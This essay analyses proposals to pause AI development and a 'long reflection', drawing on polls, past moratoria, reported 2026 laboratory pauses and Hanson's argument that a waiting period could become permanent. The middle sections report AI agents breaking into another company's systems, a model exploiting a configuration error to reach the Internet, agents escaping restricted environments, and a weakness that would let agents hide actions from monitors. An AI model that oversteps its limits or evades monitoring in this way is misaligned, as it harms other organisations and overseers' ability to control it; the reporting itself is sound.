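Arel (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Viatopia and Buy-In* that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have what they need and don't try to get the most out of even their own lives. They would probably accept restrictions on dangerous uses of AI if their health, education and material comfort still improved. Arel also thinks most people don't want very fast AI progress in every area at once.

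This makes public resistance less likely, but contented people may not fight for a pause either, and a few ambitious companies and governments are enough to keep a race going. Arel also expects advanced AI to provide the wealth that keeps people satisfied, so the argument applies better to a pause after such AI exists than to one before. And people who are happy with a good-enough life might also accept a good-enough answer about the long-term future, and see no reason to spend another decade looking for a better one.

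Polls support Arel's guess about speed. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, and 9% wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 Americans. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

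These are large majorities, and Gallup has no stake in a ban. But neither question included a drawback that people would notice, such as later medicines or lower returns on their pensions. Most people in Gallup's survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which would be hard to combine with a long pause that China didn't join. And a single poll can't show whether people who agree to start waiting would still agree after several extensions.

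### Earlier moratoria

Past pauses are better evidence about patience, because people had to live with them. These six had very different fates:

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What ended or prolonged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | One year, renewable | Nearly three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Until a conference in early 1975 | About seven months | Scientists at the conference replaced it with safety rules |
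| Commercial whaling, from the 1985/86 season | A review by 1990 | About 40 years so far | Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority |
| US state and local taxes on Internet access, from 1998 | Three years | Permanent since 2016 | Congress kept extending it, then removed the end date |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Until the government had a new policy | 38 months | The government introduced a review process for risky projects |
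| Training AI more powerful than GPT-4, 2023 | At least six months | It never started | No major company stopped |

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest of these to MacAskill's renewable pause. In August 1958 the United States offered to stop testing for a year, and to renew the pause annually if talks on inspection made progress. Britain and the Soviet Union stopped too, after two last Soviet tests in early November. President Eisenhower extended the American pause to the end of 1959. He then declared the country free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. All three countries kept to the pause even after France's first nuclear test in February 1960.

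A one-year pause in nuclear testing grew into a longer one, during the Cold War and without inspectors. But the Soviet Union secretly prepared a large series of tests and resumed in September 1961. Two months later it exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. President Kennedy said the following March that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The 1963 test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

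The prisoner's dilemma explains much of this. Each side gained by stopping together but could gain more by preparing in secret and testing first. A secret training run could give a country a much bigger advantage than a series of bomb tests, and it might be harder to detect.

The two pauses in biology ended for a better reason. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Everyone seems to have complied. Few laboratories could do this work, the scientists knew each other, and they only had to wait until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. The scientists there agreed on how carefully to contain each type of experiment, so they no longer needed the pause.

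The gain-of-function pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It depended much less on goodwill, because the US government funded the research and could withhold the money. The government still took more than three years to write a new policy for a small field. Nobody has similar control over AI companies that raise their money from private investors.

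The whaling and Internet tax moratoria lasted the longest, although the whaling moratorium continued by default while Congress had to renew the tax one. In both cases, ignoring the moratorium gave nobody much power over anyone else. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to do the same. Other countries could keep their own bans because Norway's catch of a few hundred whales didn't threaten them.

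Both moratoria also exempted some people who would have fought them. The whaling rules let Indigenous communities keep hunting for their own needs, and Congress let states that already taxed Internet access continue, which some did until 2020. Those who favored the moratoria gained from every extension. Internet users and companies avoided a tax, and environmental groups had many supporters who cared about whales. The costs fell mostly on the shrinking whaling industry and on state treasuries.

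A pause on frontier AI would be harder to keep on all these counts. Exempting the country that objected most could defeat the purpose, because that country might be the one to build superintelligence. The companies that would lose money are among the richest in the world. But a pause could have committed supporters among workers who expect AI to take their jobs. They would notice the benefit of each extra year, and might defend a pause for longer than people who worry only about the distant future.

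In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they didn't. More than 30,000 people signed, but they had no way to check which laboratories had stopped and nothing to offer those that did. One signatory, Elon Musk, had set up an AI company, xAI, that same month.

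### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

Three years later, two of the leading companies stopped some of their training, the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI developers would wait. Earlier that year, in February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. The company said the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the rule a self-interested leader would follow in the two-player example.

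OpenAI was the first to pause. In July, its AI agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

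The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone until then. The pause was still compatible with racing, since it lasted two weeks in a field where the leaders are months apart, and Liu notes that Altman still expected to release new models soon. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to stop, because its own agents had just attacked another company.

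The new monitoring will cost more than the two-week delay did. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. A company can't recover that expense by working faster later, so accepting it is better evidence that the company will pay for safety than a brief delay is.

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, but because of another incident rather than an agreement between the companies on pace. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the Internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security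 concerns*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it. Shelving it was a sacrifice for a company whose investors wanted faster growth. But OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, so its customers waited only weeks longer for a better model.

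### Washington's answer

The companies got little help from the US government. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, but nothing required OpenAI or its competitors to do so.

His refusal matters because the companies may be unable to coordinate without the government. If competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. As in the two-player example, each company might be willing to stop if the others did, but they could break the law by promising each other to stop. A law that applied to all of them would assure each company that the others would stop, without the need for such a promise.

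Amodei asked for such a law in a second essay on 30 November. Besides the outside evaluators he had already proposed, he wants independent testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing instead a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. They didn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

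Some senators were calling for action on AI by late November, but the president's position makes a law less likely. A purely American law would still leave American companies exposed to Chinese competition, although their lead of six to 12 months gives them room to wait 60 to 90 days.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei also revealed in his second essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, which makes it a better test of patience than OpenAI's pauses. He called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leaders are so close. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

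The pause is only partial, because smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November. It has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so one company is now trying something like MacAskill's renewable pause. As of early December, it had not yet made its first decision on renewal.

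Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original November schedule and won't see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The article does offer one piece of evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether it was safe to slow down would need better proof.

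Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. Deciding what counts would also be a problem under a treaty, since some work on controlling AI makes it more useful too.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread because other companies want to attract the same staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by building superintelligence as fast as it can to set this example, Anthropic also pushes the others to go faster. He accepts that the company sometimes gives up money to do the right thing, but thinks its standards are still far too low. If he is right, six weeks of restraint may not make up for how much Anthropic sped up the race in earlier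 years, though there is no good way to measure either effect.

The delay counts against the simplest version of the race model, in which nobody stops unless everyone does. Both companies stopped alone, for between 11 days and at least six weeks. Neither has given up its place among the leaders to stop, and whether either would is still unknown.

### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI spent the time almost entirely on security and on improving its models' behaviour. In August, it separated its research computers from the Internet more thoroughly, expanded its monitoring and tested its defences. In September, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

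In a review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from work on model capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

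Some of this work was on alignment, which is closer to the question of what AI should aim for. But OpenAI describes training its models to be honest about what they do, respect restrictions and stop exploiting mistakes in their tests, and people could all want these things even if they disagreed completely about the long-term future. Neither company reported using a pause to ask the public, or even its own staff, what superintelligence should be for.

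People argued about this in 2026, but the debate had little connection to the pauses. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they would rather go without superintelligence altogether than give up human control to get it. Mowshowitz describes a dispute that month over whether building very powerful AI would inevitably mean handing power to it. By then, OpenAI was training its models as usual.

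The scientists at Asilomar used their pause to work on preventing laboratory accidents, and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This narrow focus helped them reach an agreement in four days. Companies also have staff whose job is to fix security flaws, but nobody has the job of deciding what humanity should aim for.

MacAskill hopes that a little reflection would make decision-makers want more. The pauses of 2026 couldn't test this, because the companies didn't use them to reflect. A government that wanted a pause to be used for reflection would have to require this in the pause's terms, for example by making public hearings a condition of resuming training. Anthropic's delay has no such condition, and the company's decision in January will depend on its progress on security and alignment.

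## How a waiting period could become permanent

Governments might create powers to stop impatient people from cutting a reflection short, and those powers could later keep it going after it has stopped being useful. Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection could go on forever.

### Hanson's argument

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces the core of an argument Hanson published in 2021. It begins with people's small, everyday choices, which tend to move together and within a few decades can add up to a change that society could reverse only at enormous cost. Cars are an example, though not Hanson's. Most American suburbs became unlivable without a car, though no government decided that they should. Families bought cars one at a time, shops moved to where there was parking, and going back now would mean rebuilding the suburbs.

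Hanson thinks a reflection period that tried to prevent every change of this kind would need an intrusive world government, because it would have to control ordinary life as well as rockets and weapons. In his account, people living under that government would grow up in a world where little changed except the state of the debate, and many would come to see such a world as proper, or even ideal. If ending the period took a strong consensus, a small group of people who felt this way could veto every proposal to do so.

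The veto is the easiest part to fix, but the main danger may be that people get used to the reflection period. Suppose 90% of people would vote to end it at first, and that support falls by five percentage points every 25 years. If ending it takes three-quarters of the vote, they lose the chance after 75 years, or after 200 if it takes a simple majority. No voting rule will end the period if most people have come to like living in it.

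It would also be hard to tell whether people were trapped in the waiting period. If they voted to continue it after 200 years of debate, they might have found good reasons to, or they might just be unable to imagine anything else.

Hanson offers no estimate of how fast people would adapt. One reader pointed out that most of human history was much more static than the period since the Industrial Revolution, and that large political movements still try to slow or reverse change. The reader meant this as a defence of the long reflection, since people seem well suited to a static world, but if they are, they are also less likely to vote to leave one.

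Japan's history offers limited evidence about whether a long pause could become permanent. In the 1630s, its rulers restricted foreign trade to a few partners and banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, on pain of death. These rules lasted more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. A worldwide pause for reflection would have no outsiders to end it. Japan's rulers never asked people whether they wanted the isolation to continue, so it is better evidence that a government can enforce isolation than that people come to love it.

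Hanson's later writing gives a reason to doubt that any such regime would last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that immortal AI systems wouldn't necessarily have permanent values, since companies, cities and nations can also last indefinitely and their values often change. The values of the institutions running a reflection could change too. He might answer that a world authority would have no rivals to force it to change. He also expects any power that controlled Earth to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever" isn't at issue, though for most purposes a billion years is close enough to forever.

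### What an endless reflection would cost

Endless reflection would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because humanity would never fulfil its potential. Bostrom's lower estimate from 2003 implies that the Virgo Supercluster could support about ten trillion times as many people as an Earth-bound population of ten billion.

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a good outcome if it doesn't reflect, and a 60% chance if it reflects and then acts. If an endless reflection is worth nothing, reflecting is better only if the chance that it never ends is below

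1 − 50/60 ≈ 17%

If reflection raised the chance of a good outcome to only 51%, the limit would be 2%. A 1% chance that the wait never ends would reduce expected value about 10,000 times as much as the loss of galaxies during a thousand-year wait. For someone who cares mostly about the far future, making sure the reflection can end therefore matters much more than keeping it short.

People who care more about those living through an endless reflection may think it is tolerable, or at least better than the alternatives. The reader who defended static societies would rather live in one than see AI destroy humanity or economic pressure reshape human minds until they lost the values people have now. In replies that appear to be Hanson's, he says he would prefer an unconstrained version of the future in his book *The Age of Em*, in which copies of human minds run on computers and do most of the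 work. Another reader attributed the disagreement to different values, because Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards.

That explains why Hanson minds an endless reflection more than his critics do, but they have reason to worry about it too. If the reflection never ended, nobody would ever act on its conclusions, which would defeat MacAskill's purpose.

### The power to make people wait

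Stocker worries that people wouldn't wait. A 10,000-year reflection would need some 500 generations to give things up for descendants further from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Any group that expected a large reward for reaching the galaxy first would have a reason to break the agreement. The more likely a breach seemed, the less everyone else would gain by keeping the agreement. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people to it.

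He considers two ways around this. People might wait more willingly if they lived long enough to see the end, but whether to extend human life that far is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to consider. Alternatively, the reflection might take only days with the right AI, since a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done a million times a second. Stocker replies that society could still make a disastrous choice while building the computer.

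MacAskill recognises part of the problem. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on what he calls the lock-in paradox, that society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust rules stop one company from dominating a market.

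But a body that could limit the population of China or the United States would be more powerful than either. It could use that power to protect itself, and the openness it was supposed to preserve would depend on its goodwill. Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk, though Hanson accepts that more deliberation in itself probably wouldn't hurt. The problem gets worse as the temptation to cheat grows, because preventing cheating then requires harsher enforcement, which restricts the open debate that justifies it.

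The paradox is much milder for some restrictions than for others. The Antarctic Treaty has held for decades without a powerful central authority, partly because countries can inspect each other's stations. A moratorium on interstellar launches might work the same way while launches were difficult and hard to hide. But a limit on how fast a country may grow would need an authority strong enough to enforce it, possibly for centuries.

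### Whether people would think well while they waited

A long wait is useful only if people's thinking improves. MacAskill treats Aristotle's defence of slavery as the kind of mistake that more time and better minds would correct. That is probably how pure mathematics works, but Stocker doubts that moral philosophy works the same way. The Greek historian Thucydides wanted his book on the Peloponnesian War to last for all time, but he could write it only because he had lived through the war.

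Stocker also expects philosophers to defend the society that supports them, as Aristotle did. If people had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems before the reflection began, its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those systems didn't matter. They would have a similar motive to conclude that the reflection should continue. Stocker asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

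The critic who compared the long reflection to a great stagnation has a related objection to the proposal in *What We Owe the Future* to spend centuries on debate and cultural experiments before settling space. In war, trade and engineering, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. With less of that pressure, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or because people were afraid to disagree. The critic thinks this has already happened more in universities, where academics depend on each other's approval, than in businesses, which lose money when they are wrong. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a bigger share.

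The critic admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, so this last point may apply only to a harsher version of his proposal. The critic also cites Japan as a country that isolated itself and made no great advance. But in the 1680s the Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants, now a basic tool of algebra, at about the same time as Leibniz in Europe. Isolated people can evidently make progress when they can check each other's proofs. The objection is stronger for moral philosophers, who have no equivalent check.

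MacAskill wants fairly free migration between different societies, because people moving to a society is some evidence that it is better. A critic replies that a society might be pleasant to live in because it depends on others, as a society without children would depend on immigrants. A limit on each country's population could also stop people from moving to the places they like best.

If people did get worse at reasoning, they would also get worse at noticing that it was time to stop.

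### Replies from supporters

Hanson's argument applies best to the most extreme version of the proposal, the 10,000-year debate that MacAskill described in a 2018 interview, which MichaelA quotes. MacAskill wanted as little locked in as possible, and preventing all the gradual changes Hanson describes would require control over everyday life.

Ord asks for much less. Participation in his public conversation would be voluntary, and he wants only minimal international constraints. This answers much of Hanson's claim about world government, because Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

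But if ordinary life continues, small changes will keep adding up. Over five centuries, people's families, beliefs and perhaps bodies could change so much that those who finished the debate would have little in common with those who started it. Ord's version is therefore less likely to become permanent, but society might change irreversibly before the debate is over. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point, that the reflection might be too slow for its conclusions to matter.

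Minimal constraints can also grow, as MacAskill warns in Forethought's bootstrapping essay. Ord told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential without anyone noticing. Inspectors would have good reason to keep asking for more powers, because they would get the blame for a single missed probe but probably not for a thousand unnecessary refusals.

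Short renewable periods avoid a single commitment to wait for centuries. If each one expires by default, a small group can't prolong the wait by vetoing its end. But people could still get used to waiting, because by the hundredth annual renewal nearly all the voters would have grown up during the wait.

Hanson's argument matters much less for a shorter wait. It hardly applies to MacAskill's one-month pause or his convention, since nobody grows up during even a six-month pause. After a ten-year slowdown, most adults would still remember life before it, though officials and companies might have come to depend on the new rules.

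### Rules for ending a reflection

A reflection period that lapses unless people renew it can end without anyone campaigning against it. This would help if Arel is right that most people are content once they have what they need, because contented people might never organise to end a comfortable reflection period. But they might not organise to renew it either, so it could expire by default long before the reflection was finished.

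Deciding how large a majority should be needed to end the waiting period involves the same conflict. Suppose people need a century to finish reflecting, and vote every ten years on whether to end the period. At each vote before they finish, there is a 10% chance that a simple majority wants to end it, a 1% chance that three-quarters do and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. Once they have finished, these chances rise to 60%, 10% and 1%. The chances then fall by a tenth of their current value at each later vote, as people get used to waiting. The table shows the results with these invented numbers.

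| Votes needed to end the reflection | Ends too early | Ends after people finish | Never ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 65% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| Simple majority in two votes running | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| Three-quarters majority | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| Unanimity | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The last column depends entirely on people getting used to waiting. If the chances stayed at 60%, 10% and 1%, even a rule requiring unanimity would eventually allow the reflection to end, on average about a thousand years after people had finished reflecting. By Bostrom's estimate, that delay would lose only about a millionth of the future's value, as long as humanity was safe in the meantime. So Hanson's claim about how people would adapt matters more than his point about vetoes.

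Requiring two votes works well here because early majorities form by chance, and a second rarely forms ten years later. Sweden amends its constitution in a similar way, with two votes in parliament and a general election between them. But if most people stayed impatient for a whole generation, they would win both votes.

Governments could also require a three-quarters majority to end the reflection during the first century and a simple majority after that. With the same numbers, about 90% of the time the reflection would end after people had finished reflecting. But this relies on knowing beforehand that a century is enough. If people needed two centuries, they would stop too early 68% of the time.

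It might be better to end the waiting period based on what people have achieved than on how long they have spent reflecting. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord's aims from *The Precipice*. He hopes people will find the true answer about the best future or, failing that, the answer they would converge on under ideal reflection. If neither is possible, he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. People could therefore finish without agreeing on everything, which weakens Hanson's assumption that ending the period would take a strong consensus. But *Reading List Preview* doubts that people could ever know they had considered every moral view worth considering, including those of cultures that don't exist yet.

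People could instead end the waiting period once new arguments had almost stopped changing anyone's mind. This rule would help prevent a permanent wait, because it would end reflection that had stalled as well as reflection that had succeeded. But a government that wanted to settle space early could meet the condition by censoring new arguments.

Fixing the conditions in advance doesn't guarantee that people will stick to them. Supporters of the whaling moratorium presented it partly as time to improve the science. In 1994, the International Whaling Commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catches, but its members never agreed on the inspection rules to go with it. Many of them had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, so better science was no longer enough to persuade them to lift the moratorium.

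One safeguard is to set a deadline and agree beforehand on what happens if people haven't reached a conclusion by then. MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe into ten billion equal shares, one for each person, and letting people trade them. With about ten billion reachable galaxies, everyone would get roughly one. But people who expected to do worse under a negotiated agreement than under this default would have a reason to stall until the deadline.

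Philosophers and inspectors whose jobs depended on the reflection would have a personal reason to prolong it, so governments could limit their terms. But rotating them wouldn't prevent the problem Hanson describes if every replacement had grown up in the same static world. Recruiting from societies that lived in different ways would help more. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* argues that anyone who wants cultures to stay open to change should think about the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, and criticises MacAskill for showing little interest in them.

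People would also need the freedom to argue for ending the reflection and to form parties that campaigned to end it. *Reading List Preview* warns that people who have reflected for a long time may decide that anyone who still disagrees hasn't reflected enough. Legal protection for dissenters would help, but inspectors might find it hard to respect, because a party that wanted to settle the stars and a group planning a secret launch would both attract rocket engineers, and inspectors could mistake one for the other.

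Governments could reduce the conflict between these rules by ending the reflection period in stages. A simple majority might be enough to allow supervised outposts in the outer Solar System, because people could still close them if they changed their minds. Self-copying interstellar probes would come last and need a second vote some years later. But launching them would still be irreversible, and a rule strict enough to stop a temporary majority from doing so might also let a contented minority block them forever.
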